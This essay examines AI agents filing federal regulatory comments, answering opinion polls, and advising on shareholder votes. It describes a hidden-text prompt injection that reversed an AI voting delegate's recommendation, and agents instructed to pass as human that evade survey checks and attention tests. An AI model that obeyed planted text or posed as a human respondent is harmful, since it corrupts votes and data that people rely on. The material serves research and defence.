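On regulations.gov, the website where most US federal agencies collect comments on proposed rules, inflating a count was even easier. Anyone who attached a file to a comment had to say whether it contained comments from more than one person or organisation. If they answered yes, the form asked how many, accepted any number from 1 to 999,999, and added it to the total the site displayed. An organisation could use the question to report the signatures on a petition, but anyone could enter a false number.

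Christopher Marcum and Abigail Haddad, who study federal comment data, tested this in July 2026 on a proposal from the Bureau of Land Management. The count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) also write that reporters said a White House proposal on federal grants had drawn 500,000 comments, when the real number was about 164,000. A single filer could have added the whole difference, though nobody has shown who did.

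The two analysts then compared the received and published totals for a random sample of 300 proposed rules. The two totals were close for most rules, but a maintenance order for one type of Airbus aircraft showed 656,575 comments received and 4 published. Such a gap can have an innocent explanation. The Environmental Protection Agency often publishes one letter to represent thousands of identical ones, which probably explains why a recent water rule showed 121,798 comments received and 2,095 published.

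The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on 4 September 2026 and soon relabelled the total as the number of "comment submissions" received. By late October it had not corrected the old totals.

The new label is more accurate, but the number of submissions can still differ from the number of people behind them. A petition with 5,000 signatures in one file would presumably now count once, while fifty comments from Nora's agent would count fifty times.

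### Weighing reasons and counting names

The inflated totals should have had little legal effect. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal rulemaking, requires agencies to "consider and respond to significant comments", as the Supreme Court summarized the duty in 2015 (quoted in Federal Register, 2021). A comment is significant if it raises a point that could change the agency's decision. *How Many Comments is a Lot* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) notes that the Act does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive.

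Suppose an agency proposes a limit on aircraft noise. Ten thousand people write that it would cost too much, and one engineer shows that the agency counted the same savings twice. The agency can answer the ten thousand together, but it must also answer the engineer. If it ignores her and she is right, a court may strike down the rule, which it would not do merely because most commenters disliked it.

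The difference can be written simply. If Rᵢ is the set of distinct reasons in comment i, a tally of n comments reports n, while an official who weighs reasons looks at

R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ

Fifty versions of one comment add fifty to n, but no more to the combined set than the first version did.

Congress has good reasons for this approach. An agency has only the powers that a statute gives it, and must usually justify a rule by the factors in that statute, such as safety or cost. People also choose whether to comment, so counting comments would not measure what the public as a whole wants and would favor the side with the larger mailing list.

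Agencies have some reason to consider how many people respond. Under the Act, people can submit "views" as well as data and arguments, and a resident who can't write a technical comment may still have a strong interest in the result. A large response can also be a sign that an agency has overlooked a group of people or that a rule will be hard to enforce.

Officials and reporters notice totals because they are easy to understand and compare. Agencies usually state how many comments they received, according to *Public Commenting Tips* (2026), a guide from the lawyers' group LDAD. Marcum and Paine, who both used to read public comments as federal officials, say that a total above 100,000 can bring a proposal a lot of press coverage. They also say that few comments in these huge dockets contain information that would help improve the rule. Such dockets are becoming more common. Regulations.gov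 published an average of about 279,000 comments a year from 2008 to 2015 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025, and a few dockets received very large shares of them.

Weighing reasons protects an agency from duplicate comments but not from many different arguments. An AI agent could write two hundred objections to the noise rule, each plausible enough that staff would have to check it. The agency would need to answer each point only once, however many people made it, but if only three of the objections were sound, finding them could take weeks.

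In 2021 ACUS took no position on how much the number of comments should matter, but it is now looking at the subject again. In April 2026 it sought a consultant for a project on processing public comments, which is meant to lead to a formal recommendation, according to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026). On 26 October it asked the public how agencies handle rulemaking comments. A recommendation would not bind agencies, but it could tell them how to report a total without suggesting that it measures public support.

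### The Comment Integrity and Management Act

Congress is considering a more direct response. Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, introduced the *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026) in the House in July. The House Oversight Committee approved an amended version on 22 July by 24 votes to 19. Legis1 shows that the vote followed party lines, with Republicans in favour and Democrats against. In August, LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) listed no later step. The bill would still have to pass the full House and the Senate.

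The committee's chair, James Comer, offered the revised text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026). Its main clauses work as follows:

- **Human check.** When someone files a comment electronically, the agency must verify "to the greatest extent possible" whether a human being submitted it. The clause does not tell the agency what to do if the answer is no.
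- **Mass comments.** The agency must make a reasonable effort to identify mass comments and label the public copies. A mass comment belongs to an organised submission of a "large volume" of identical or substantively identical comments from different signatories. The bill does not say how many make a large volume.
- **Computer-generated comments.** These are comments "the substance of which is primarily generated by computer software", including AI. The bill neither bans them nor requires a label. Each agency would have a year to write its own policy on publishing and considering them.
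- **Guidance and research.** The White House budget office would have 240 days to advise agencies on carrying out these duties. Within two years, Congress's auditors would report on how to identify computer-generated comments and how common they are.

The original bill would have let agencies publish one example of a mass comment if they stated how many matching copies they had received. The revised text drops both provisions, so readers would learn from a label that a comment was part of a campaign, but not how large the campaign was. Omitting the count would avoid giving official weight to a number that might include forgeries, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to check an agency's total.

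Both versions say that the bill does not affect how agencies consider mass comments, and call such comments "a vital part of the regulatory process". Neither version gives computer-generated comments the same protection, so an agency could adopt a policy of giving them less attention. The bill does, however, leave in place the duty to consider relevant material. An agency would still take a legal risk by ignoring the engineer's point about double-counted savings, even if a machine had written it.

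### One sincere comment from an agent

Suppose Nora lives under a flight path and sincerely supports the noise rule. Her agent helps her file one comment under her own name. Whether the bill's two tests cover her depends on how she and the agent divided the work.

| What Nora and her agent do | Did a human submit it? | Is it computer-generated? |
|---|---|---|
| She writes it and the agent files it | Unclear | No |
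| She gives her reasons, the agent words them, and she files it | Yes | Probably not |
| She states her position, the agent finds the reasons, and she approves and files it | Yes | Probably |
| She states her position, and the agent finds the reasons and files it | Unclear | Probably |

The "unclear" answers come from the word "submitted". If a court followed the Ninth Circuit's reasoning in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, it would treat the agent as Nora's tool and Nora as the person submitting the comment. But an agency has to check the comment as it arrives, probably with something like a CAPTCHA, which could reject a comment she had written herself because software pressed the button. The federal bill has no clause like the one in California's SB 1159 on people's ordinary use of AI.

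The definition of a computer-generated comment has a different weakness. If Nora can't afford a lawyer and approves arguments that her agent found, her comment probably falls within the definition, even though she agrees with every word. An airline's comment doesn't if its lawyer thinks of every argument, because a human being has generated the substance. An agency has some reason to care about the difference, because a model can invent facts that Nora may not know enough to catch. It could address that risk by asking her to confirm which facts come from her own experience and to give sources for the rest.

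The bill also fits poorly with the problem that Higgins says led to it. The House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026) quotes him recalling that he found identical comments from false profiles, including one man who sent the same comment from many email addresses. That man would pass the human check every time. The agency might label his comments as a mass submission, because they would appear to come from different signatories, but it would give the same label to a genuine campaign by thousands of people. To tell the two apart, the agency would have to check that the people named had agreed to the comments and that each was a separate person, and the bill requires neither check.

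## Polls answered by AI agents

Washington's sign-in list counted whoever turned up. Pollsters try to represent the whole public, either by choosing people at random or by weighting volunteers' answers. With either method, they assume that each answer comes from a different person.

### How online panels recruit and pay

Many online pollsters buy answers from a panel, a pool of people whom a company has signed up to take surveys. On sites such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), members give demographic details and opinions in exchange for money or gift cards (Zulkey, 2024). A survey that takes a few minutes may pay a dollar or two. These panels are called "opt-in" because their members volunteer. In address-based sampling, pollsters instead invite people at randomly chosen home addresses, which usually costs much more.

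In a poll of 1,600 Americans, each respondent represents roughly 165,000 adults. Opt-in pollsters also weight their samples, so if young renters make up 10% of the public but only 5% of the sample, each young renter's answers count double. Someone who answers twice, or falsely claims to be a young renter, therefore represents hundreds of thousands of people she may have nothing in common with.

### Westwood's synthetic respondent

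Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, describes an AI agent he built to pose as a survey respondent. For each trial, he gave it a random identity, including an age, education, income and home state. The agent kept a record of its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. He analysed 43,800 responses to 139 questions.

His best-known figure, a 99.8% pass rate, comes from a smaller set of 6,000 trials on attention checks, which are questions designed to catch people who aren't reading. The agent failed ten trials. It was also easy to bias. Without partisan instructions, it chose the Republican 38.3% of the time in a question about the 2028 presidential election. One instruction to favour the Republicans raised that to 97.3%, and one to favour the Democrats cut it to 1%.

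Westwood then took seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, with an average of 1,599 respondents, and calculated how many fake responses, all favoring the same candidate, would have altered each result. Between 10 and 52 would have changed which candidate led, and 55 to 97 would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error.

### The arithmetic of a close poll

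Suppose a pollster interviews 1,600 people. Candidate A has 768 supporters (48%), candidate B has 752 (47%), and 80 people are undecided. If an attacker adds k fake respondents who all back B, then B leads once

752 + k > 768

so 17 fakes are enough. They would make up about 1% of the enlarged sample.

A careful reader would not have called A the leader in the first place. The 95% margin of error on the gap between the candidates is

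1.96 × √[(0.48 + 0.47 − 0.01²) / 1,600] ≈ 4.8 percentage points

so a one-point lead could easily be chance. To give B a lead that looked real, the attacker would need about 95 fakes.

A larger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't reduce the error from fake respondents if their share stays the same. If 1% of respondents are fakes who all back B, they will cancel a one-point lead over B in a poll of any size.

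Getting fake respondents into the poll is the harder part. If a panel has 200,000 genuine members and picks respondents at random, an attacker would need more than 2,000 false accounts to expect 17 of them in the sample. Fewer would be enough if the panel filled places first come, first served. Westwood acknowledges that an attacker would have to create accounts and get the panel to select them, but he did not test this step. He produced most of his data without sending the answers through a survey website.

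### The critics and Prolific's study

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) accept that an agent can complete a survey if someone gives it a link. But they argue that on a managed panel it would also need a credible account history and would have to pass checks on its device and its behaviour over many surveys. They accuse Westwood of confusing such agents with people who ask a chatbot for help with an answer.

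They also complain that he withheld his code, which is only partly fair. Westwood published his analysis code but held back the scripts that enter answers into a survey site, to prevent misuse. PNAS, the journal that published his paper, rejected the critique in May 2026. One of the critique's five authors works for Prolific, and another used to advise the company.

The Prolific employee, Andrew Gordon, also led *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), which Prolific funded. His team first tested the company's detection tool on surveys whose origin they knew. The tool flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by humans, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. The team then surveyed 5,200 people from ten platforms. The tool flagged 11% to 16% of responses from MTurk and at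 most 1% from each of the other platforms.

The tool flagged none of the 124 people as AI, but that is still compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 2.4% at 95% confidence. The more important limit is that the 125 AI surveys came from only five agents, which completed 25 each. Four were commercial products and Prolific had built the other, so the result is little evidence of how the tool would perform against an agent designed to beat it. The responses it flagged on MTurk looked more like those of old-fashioned scripted bots than those of language models, which did better than humans on most of the study's quality measures.

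Westwood told Retraction Watch that he had declined an invitation to collaborate on the study. He said that Prolific had a financial stake in the result, and that nobody could verify the result because the company had not opened its tool to outside researchers. Two of the authors are Prolific employees and a third is a past adviser, while the others said the company had not paid them. Although the study also cleared most of Prolific's competitors, every panel gains if clients stop worrying about agents.

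### Browser agents that refuse, and agents that don't

Westwood built his own agent, but most people would use a commercial one that works in a web browser. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin gave three of these commercial agents a short survey about drones and privacy (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). They ran each agent 90 times, varying the survey and the user's instructions.

Gemini refused every time, while Claude completed 35 surveys and Perplexity 28. The agents completed far fewer surveys when the opening asked people not to use AI: Claude stopped in all 30 runs and Perplexity finished only 7. Telling the agents to avoid detection also tended to make them refuse more often. In 61 of the 63 completed surveys, the agent admitted that AI had been involved.

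Other agents are less likely to disclose that they are AI. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) tested nine agent set-ups 40 times each in early 2026. They told the agents to present themselves as human, and only one of the nine regularly disclosed its use of AI. Every agent failed at least one of the study's checks, but no single check reliably caught all nine. Written answers were the best way to tell the agents from a comparison group of 3,242 people. Three set-ups used open-weight models on the researchers' own computer, where the only running cost was electricity. Even if a provider makes its agent refuse surveys, people can still use a different model at home to answer them.

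Checks that rely on pictures have a different weakness, because AI models can read the descriptions attached to the pictures in the page's code. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026), in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, ran three small open models through a test survey 600 times. The models could not process images, but they passed every embedded attention check. Removing the descriptions sharply reduced their accuracy, though it had less effect on a model that could process images. Blind people's screen readers use the same descriptions, so removing them could shut out some human respondents.

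### How common agents are

The most informative estimate comes from researchers independent of the panels. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person to measure how often the tests wrongly flagged a human. They kept the five that worked best, and 2.4% of the 211 people failed at least one of them. The tests caught every commercial agent that worked without human help.

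On seven online platforms, the share of respondents who failed ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on MTurk. If the tests catch every agent, r is the share who fail and f is the false-positive rate, then the share of agents is

p = (r − f) / (1 − f)

which gives about 3.7% for Prolific and 40% for MTurk. Neither figure is firm. Only 200 people took the survey through Prolific, and the difference between them and the in-person group could be chance. Some online respondents may also have failed because they looked up an answer or pasted in text themselves.

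That probably helps explain why these rates are higher than those Gordon's team found. Using a chatbot for part of a survey seems to be more common than having an agent complete all of it. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin found signs of AI help in 8% of 50 responses from Prolific and 84% of 49 from MTurk, but no sign of browser agents. MTurk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

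Even specialists can mistake people for bots. Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) suspected that several of the 39 Prolific participants in a reaction-time experiment were bots, as they reported in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* They later accepted, in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, that the patterns they had relied on could not prove it.

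Undetected agents would make all these estimates too low. Zhang and colleagues asked an expert who knew their tests in full to build an agent that could pass them, and the tests never caught the final version. That agent cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1, so they doubt anyone would use one like it to earn money. Their argument is weak for people who want to change the result rather than earn the fee. At that price, the 17 fakes that put candidate B ahead would cost about $106 to run, although the attacker would still need the accounts and advance knowledge of the tests.

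### Who sends the agent

In a Sybil attack on a poll, an outsider invents many respondents. Surveys with a public link are the easiest target because respondents don't have to join a panel. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes one such survey, which opened in September 2025 and was expected to attract about 60 responses. It received 32 in the first three weeks, then the total jumped to 2,334 in the fourth. The researchers suspected that AI had generated most of the responses, but the jump does not show how many people were responsible.

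A panel member who sends an agent to collect her fee has one account and appears once, but the answers aren't hers. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, point out that an agent can review a shampoo fluently without having used it. Agents sent to collect fees have no candidate to promote, so they distort a poll less than an attacker's agents would. With no partisan instruction, Westwood's agent preferred the Democrat for 2028 by 18 points. If agents like it made up 6% of a poll in which the human respondents split evenly, they would create a Democratic lead of about 1.1 points. The same number of fake respondents all backing one candidate would create a lead of 6 points.

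Suppose that Nora belongs to a panel and her agent answers the housing questionnaire once, exactly as she would have. The poll's estimate is the same as if she had answered herself. Her agent might even improve the poll, because busy people often ignore surveys, and a sample that included their real views would be more representative of the public.

The difficulty is the phrase "exactly as she would have". Nora may have no opinion on zoning until someone asks her, and a pollster may want to know that. But an agent that had read her emails about a dispute with her landlord might infer a firm position and report it. A poll full of such inferences would make public opinion look more settled than it is. In a survey experiment, where the researcher shows people an argument and measures their reaction, Nora's agent would have no reaction of hers to report.

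A small error also matters more when many agents make it. If agent i reports its user's true view plus a shared error b and a personal error eᵢ, the personal errors tend to cancel in a large sample, but b remains. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports for the Pew Research Center that "digital twins", AI models meant to answer as particular people would, estimated public opinion poorly, especially for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. An agent that Nora had instructed herself might do better, but that needs separate evidence.

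If Nora disclosed that she used an agent, a pollster could account for this by labeling her answers, interviewing a random sample of agent users in person, and measuring how far their answers differed from their agents' answers. Without disclosure, the pollster cannot distinguish her accurate answers from ones that an agent made up for the fee.

### What a panel's contracts can enforce

Survey panels set rules for their members and make promises to their clients. Prolific, for example, credits researchers twice what they paid for any participant its checks flag as "low authenticity". This gives the company a reason to look for agents, but clients still depend on the company's own test.

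Against members, a panel's practical penalties are to withhold the fee and close the account, since nobody will sue over $1.50. Suppose an agent costs 5 cents to run, the panel catches it with probability q, and the account is worth V in future earnings. Sending the agent makes money on average only if

(1 − q) × $1.50 − $0.05 > q × V

If the panel catches one agent in twenty, the threat of a ban makes cheating unprofitable for any member whose account is worth more than $27.50. But if a banned member can open another account in minutes, losing the old one costs almost nothing, and cheating is profitable even when the panel catches most agents. The penalty therefore works only if the panel can recognise people it has already banned.

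A panel also has to avoid punishing honest members. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 respondents are agents, and the panel's tests catch all ten but also flag 2.4% of humans, as the five tests did in person. That is about 24 humans, so roughly seven in ten of the accused would be innocent. A flag can justify leaving an answer out of a poll, but a panel should have more evidence before it refuses to pay someone. Xu and Malkin complain that Prolific's complicated rules on rejecting answers probably lead researchers to report too few suspected cases, but those rules also protect honest members who are wrongly flagged.

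Agency law allows an agreement to rule out delegation, so a panel can require Nora to answer in person. She would then break the contract by sending an agent, even a perfectly accurate one. The panel has a fair reason for this rule, because it can sometimes detect software but has no practical way to confirm that the software reported her views accurately. The contract does little to deter an outsider who uses false identities, and someone who floods a public link with responses may never have agreed to a contract.

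### Screening the answers or verifying the person

Pollsters can test whether the answers look human, or check who holds the account.

| Who sends the agent | Screening the answers | Verifying the person |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider with many accounts | Works if the tests catch the agent | Makes each extra account much harder to get |
| A panel member collecting fees | Works if the tests catch the agent | Does little, because she is a real member |
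| Nora, whose agent is accurate | Removes a correct answer | Does nothing, because she is a real member |

Screening becomes less reliable as agents improve, and asking harder questions is a poor remedy. Westwood warns that harder questions could exclude people who have less education or speak English as a second language. Zhang and colleagues recommend combining several tests and changing them regularly, because the only agent that always passed was designed by someone who knew the tests in advance.

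Verification can also exclude real people. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) compared three ways of removing bad respondents from a Pew survey of 11,114 opt-in panel members in November 2024: trap questions, a commercial screening system, and matching people to a national file of registered voters. None reliably solved the problem, and matching made the estimates less accurate because it removed genuine respondents. A real person can fail to match because she isn't registered, has moved, or won't give a pollster her name. The survey took place before browser agents were widely available, so it is better evidence of verification's drawbacks than of its value against AI.

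Some panels combine several sources instead. Verasight, a survey company with a stake in the subject, says it checks members' phone numbers, public records and locations, and whether their answers stay consistent across surveys. That would make 2,000 false accounts very hard to maintain, but it also means that a company collecting opinions on sensitive subjects knows exactly who holds them. A personhood credential could limit each person to one account while revealing less about them.

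Neither method shows who is answering the survey. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts in which people buy and sell MTurk worker identification numbers. Any checks the first owner of an account passed still count for the buyer. Westwood raises the same objection to identity checks at the start of a survey, since a verified person can then let an agent answer.

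He suggests that pollsters who need reliable data return to methods such as address-based sampling, which he considers probably immune to the attack he describes. Outsiders cannot volunteer for such a poll, however many identities they have. Someone who is invited could still pass the invitation to their agent, but that would affect only one answer in 1,600.

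## Proxy ballots: JPMorgan's Proxy IQ and a political scientist's AI delegate

A pollster has good reason to want Nora's answers from Nora herself, but a company expects nearly all its shareholders to vote through someone else. Long-standing rules govern people who vote on another's behalf.

### Voting through a person

A proxy is someone a shareholder authorises to vote her shares at a company meeting. Nora holds her 120 shares through a broker, as most small investors do. Before the meeting she receives a proxy statement, which covers the directors standing for election, executives' pay and any proposals from other shareholders. She marks her choices online, the broker passes them on, and a named proxy casts the votes. She can usually change her choices until voting closes.

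Many shareholders never vote. When Goldman Sachs asked its investors in 2025 to approve executive pay that included large retention bonuses, the holders of about a quarter of its shares did not vote, according to *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode* (Hunter, 2026).

If Nora's savings are in a fund, the fund's manager normally votes the shares. A large manager may have to vote at thousands of shareholder meetings a year, most of them in spring, so it usually buys research and voting recommendations from a proxy adviser. Two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, dominate this business, with a combined market share of around 97% in 2024, according to the trade publication Banking Dive. ECGI's *Can AI Be an Unbiased Proxy Advisor* reports that about a quarter of mutual funds leave their voting entirely to ISS's recommendations. It also says the advisers have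 a conflict of interest because they sell consulting to companies whose ballots they assess.

A manager that votes for clients is a fiduciary, so it must put their interests before its own. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Investment Management Head Addresses Proxy Voting* (2026) reproduces a speech by Brian Daly, who runs the division of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that oversees fund managers. Daly summarised the duty as voting "in the client's best interests, on an informed basis". A manager may abstain if voting would cost the client more than it is worth, and a client can agree in advance that the manager will vote rarely or never.

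Being faithful to Nora therefore means something different for a fund manager than for her own agent. The manager has to serve her interests as an investor, not her opinions. If she dislikes an oil merger that would increase her fund's value, the manager does its job by voting for the merger. Some managers now let investors choose among voting policies, so investors' opinions can influence the votes.

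Public elections allow much less delegation. In a UK parliamentary election, a voter who cannot get to the polling station may vote by post or name a proxy. To appoint a proxy for a single election, she must give a reason, such as work, travel or disability. The proxy must be a person who is registered to vote, and must show photo identification at the polling station. Since the Elections Act 2022 took effect, nobody may act as proxy for more than four people, and at most two can be ordinary voters living in the UK. The others must be overseas voters or people such as soldiers posted abroad.

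These limits make it hard for one person to collect many votes by pressure, payment or deceit, and they ensure that there is a named individual to prosecute if someone tries. An AI agent could not qualify as a proxy. Even if Parliament changed that, a cap of four would have little effect unless every copy of the same agent counted as one proxy. Company law has no such cap because votes are counted by share, and a manager may lawfully vote millions of shares for thousands of clients.

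### What JPMorgan's tool does

In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management business told clients that it would stop using proxy advisers for votes at US companies. An in-house AI tool, Proxy IQ, would analyse data from more than 3,000 annual meetings instead. The tool would manage the voting process and give recommendations to portfolio managers, who choose a fund's investments, according to a summary of the original Wall Street Journal report in *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026).

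JPMorgan's later documents also describe an advisory tool. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026) says that the in-house system "supports stewardship and investment teams" and that the company uses AI to assess filings, gather data and summarise research. In *Letter to Shareholders*, Erdoes (2026) calls the service "Proxy Voting powered by SpectrumIQ" and dates its full use to 1 April 2026.

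Under J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026), regional committees of senior investment, legal, compliance and risk staff approve the voting rules every year. Some rules fix the vote in advance, and staff who depart from one must record why. Staff consider votes on executive pay, contested board elections and most social or environmental proposals individually. An employee called a proxy administrator decides which of these need a portfolio manager's judgement and which the company can settle from experience with similar cases.

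Portfolio managers can also disagree with one another. In 2025, before the tool was in full use, some of JPMorgan's managers backed Goldman Sachs's pay package and others opposed it, so JPMorgan split its vote. It did so on only about 2% of the 100,672 proposals it voted on that year.

JPMorgan still relies on outside firms more than the announcement suggested. They transmit its voting instructions and decide the vote in some cases, including certain conflicts of interest and some index funds.

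The $7 trillion figure that news reports often attach to Proxy IQ is roughly the total client assets in JPMorgan's asset and wealth management division, including bonds, cash and money the division does not manage. The asset management business oversaw $4.3 trillion at the end of 2025, of which about $1.3 trillion was in equities. Some of its mixed portfolios also hold shares, but Proxy IQ covers only votes at US companies.

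Proxy IQ is at the second degree of delegation, where software advises and a person decides. How much the person adds depends on how much time they have for each proposal. JPMorgan has 31 stewardship specialists, about one for every 3,200 proposals in 2025. They work with more than 1,000 investment staff, but they probably don't check every AI summary of a routine item against the original filing, so an error in a summary could affect a vote.

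In his January speech, Daly welcomed the use of AI agents for this work but warned that managers would need to review what the agents produce. Dechert's *SEC’s Daly Renews Call for Engagement on Advisers Voting Proxies* reports that his division's staff were working on policy in this area in July. In August, Daly said that proxy voting was "not in a good place", according to Debevoise's *Director Daly’s Remarks Highlight Division of Investment Management Priorities* (2026).

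### Hall's personal delegate

The JPMorgan news prompted Andrew Hall, a political scientist at Stanford University, to build two voting advisers. He describes them in Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, where he also discloses consulting income from Meta and a16z crypto, an investment firm.

For the first, Hall used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. He worked with it to write a summary of his views on how companies should be run, including his preference for transparency and his dislike of proposals that put ideology ahead of evidence. He then gave the model a real shareholder proposal for Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems. The delegate recommended voting against it, for the reasons Hall would have given.

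Next he added text to the proposal that the model could read but a person could not see. The hidden text included false claims about which investors and advisers supported the proposal. The delegate now recommended voting in favour. Hall says current models often notice this kind of trick and refuse to go along with it, but it still sometimes works.

The first result is weak evidence of fidelity. The question had two main answers, Hall judged the match himself, and his summary had already given the model his objections to proposals of this type. In a better test, he would record his votes on fifty proposals before seeing the delegate's. The reversal is stronger evidence, because one success is enough to show that an attack is possible, though not how often it would work. Hall gives no success rate.

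### The version that imitated ISS

Hall's second adviser ran on an older Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4. He wrote instructions based on ISS's principles, tried them on 35 real shareholder proposals, and compared the adviser's recommendations with ISS's. With the right wording, they matched on over 90% of the proposals.

Agreement on 32 of the 35 would be just enough to pass 90%. If the 35 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 78% to 97%. Agreement on new proposals may well be lower, because Hall measured success on the same proposals he used to find wording that worked. A simple rule might also score well. If ISS had opposed 25 of the 35, software that always voted no would have agreed with it 71% of the time.

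A larger study, Lee and Souther's *Beyond Bias* (2026), found less agreement. It gave ISS's guidelines to one of Meta's Llama models, which matched ISS's advice on 75% of shareholder proposals. Mismatches were more common at companies that disclosed a governance consultant. Lee and Souther read this as a sign that companies can influence ISS's advice, so some of the mismatches may not have been model errors.

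Agreement with ISS is the wrong target for a manager whose duty is to clients. *The AI Proxy Advisor*, a study from April 2026, used share prices instead. It concentrated on proposals that narrowly passed or failed, since chance largely decides the outcome of those votes. It reports that returns were about one percentage point higher when shareholders voted as a machine-learning model recommended than when they did not. That is a large effect for one vote, but it comes from close contests and may not hold for the many proposals that win or lose easily.

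Hall's more useful finding was that small changes to his instructions changed the results. An adviser told to stress "long-term shareholder value" agreed with ISS at a noticeably different rate from one told to stress "stakeholder accountability". Both phrases sound reasonable, and a client might not guess that they would lead to different votes. When a model replaces a proxy adviser, the votes therefore still depend on someone's values, and whoever writes the instructions has an influence that the published guidelines may not reveal.

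The ISS imitation was harder to sway than a model without those instructions, but Hall still reversed its advice on a proposal that Disney publish figures on its diversity programmes. This time he used visible text, adding a section that claimed large investors considered the subject a priority. He concedes that such a section would look out of place in a real proposal.

Anthropic has since released stronger models than the two Hall used. He does not appear to have repeated the tests on them, so it is unclear whether the same methods would still work. Kekst CNC, a communications consultancy, tested a different weakness. It gave leading models documents that nobody had tampered with and asked how they would have voted in contested board elections from 2023 to 2025. The models sided with activist investors more often than ISS and Glass Lewis had, according to its analysis for the Harvard Law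 School Forum on Corporate Governance. A tendency shared by several popular models could affect more votes than a hidden message in one proposal.

### Who answers for a manipulated vote

If a hidden message led Nora's agent to vote her 120 shares the wrong way, the company would still count the vote, because it came through her account and the company had no reason to doubt it. If a human agent had cast the vote, those facts would normally be enough to establish apparent authority. Nora could replace the vote if she noticed before voting closed. After that, she would have little to claim for, because 120 shares almost never change a result and most shareholder proposals are only requests that the board may ignore.

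A fund manager bears more responsibility. If JPMorgan relied on a corrupted summary, it could not defend itself to clients by blaming the software, just as it could not blame a careless analyst. The legal issue would be whether it had taken reasonable care. SEC rules require managers who vote for clients to adopt and carry out written procedures designed to serve the clients' interests. Now that Hall has published the weakness, a manager that never tested its tool against hidden text would struggle to show that its procedures were reasonable. The SEC could act on that failure alone, but a client who sued for damages would have to show that the vote changed the outcome and that the outcome cost her money, which is realistic only for something like a close merger vote.

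Managers can reduce this risk cheaply. Before the model reads a document, software can strip out any text that people can't see. Hall also suggests telling models to disregard claims about who supports a proposal and to focus on what it would make the company do. He would also warn users when small changes in wording reverse the advice. A manager could run the model on each proposal with ten versions of the instructions, and send the proposal to a person unless all ten produced the same advice.

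Anthropic, the model's provider, is a less obvious defendant because it did not know that Hall would use Claude to vote, and Hall wrote the instructions. A company that sold a finished voting product would have a weaker defense, because it would know which documents its model would read and who might want to tamper with them. A claim under the federal proxy rules would still be difficult, because the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., has limited the use of those rules against firms that give voting advice, as Mondaq's *JPMorgan's Split With Proxy Advisers a Harbinger for the 2026 Proxy Season* reports.

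### Whether the law reaches text written for machines

The person who planted the text is the most blameworthy, and SEC Rule 14a-9 might apply to them. The rule forbids soliciting shareholders' votes with a false or misleading statement about a material fact. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important in deciding how to vote.

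The rule covers written communications of every kind and does not require that a human read them. But the test of importance assumes a human reader, and no reported case seems to have applied it to words that only software could see. A court could reasonably ask whether the claim would have mattered to a shareholder who had seen it. The likely results differ with the kind of text:

| Text in the proxy materials | Would Rule 14a-9 apply? |
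|---|---|
| A false claim, visible to everyone | Yes, if the claim is material |
| A false claim that only software can read | Probably |
| A hidden instruction to vote a certain way, with no factual claim | Unclear, because an instruction is neither true nor false |
| Accurate, visible wording chosen because popular models respond well to it | No |

Hiding the text would at least help to prove intent. Some invisible text has an innocent purpose, such as describing pictures for screen readers, but a hidden command to voting software has none.

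Companies are also a partial safeguard. A shareholder's proposal and supporting statement may not exceed 500 words, and the company receives them months before the meeting. It can exclude material that breaks Rule 14a-9, although Daly notes that SEC staff stopped reviewing most such exclusions in November 2025, so a company now does so at its own risk. Nobody outside the company checks the board's own text in the same way, and that text makes up most of the proxy statement. A board fighting to keep its seats has as much reason as an activist to write for machines.

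Hall worries most about the last row of the table. He imagines a California ballot in 2028 on which campaigns have drafted a housing measure by testing phrases on the leading models, much as websites tune their pages for search engines. Rule 14a-9 does not apply to ballot measures, and it would not help if it did, because the text need not contain anything false. Campaigners have always chosen words to please their audience, but an author can privately test thousands of versions on the same model that will advise many of the voters, which no one could do with human readers.

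### Two advisers or three systems

Hall fears that a few dominant AI systems will replace the two dominant proxy advisers. In his scenario, three systems control 80% of proxy votes within five years, and anyone who wants to win a vote studies how those three respond.

One common measure of concentration squares each firm's share of a market and adds the results, so that a monopoly scores 1. In 2021, ISS had 48% of the assets under advice and Glass Lewis 42%. If Hall's three systems were equal in size, each would have about 26.7%:

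today's advisers: 0.48² + 0.42² ≈ 0.41

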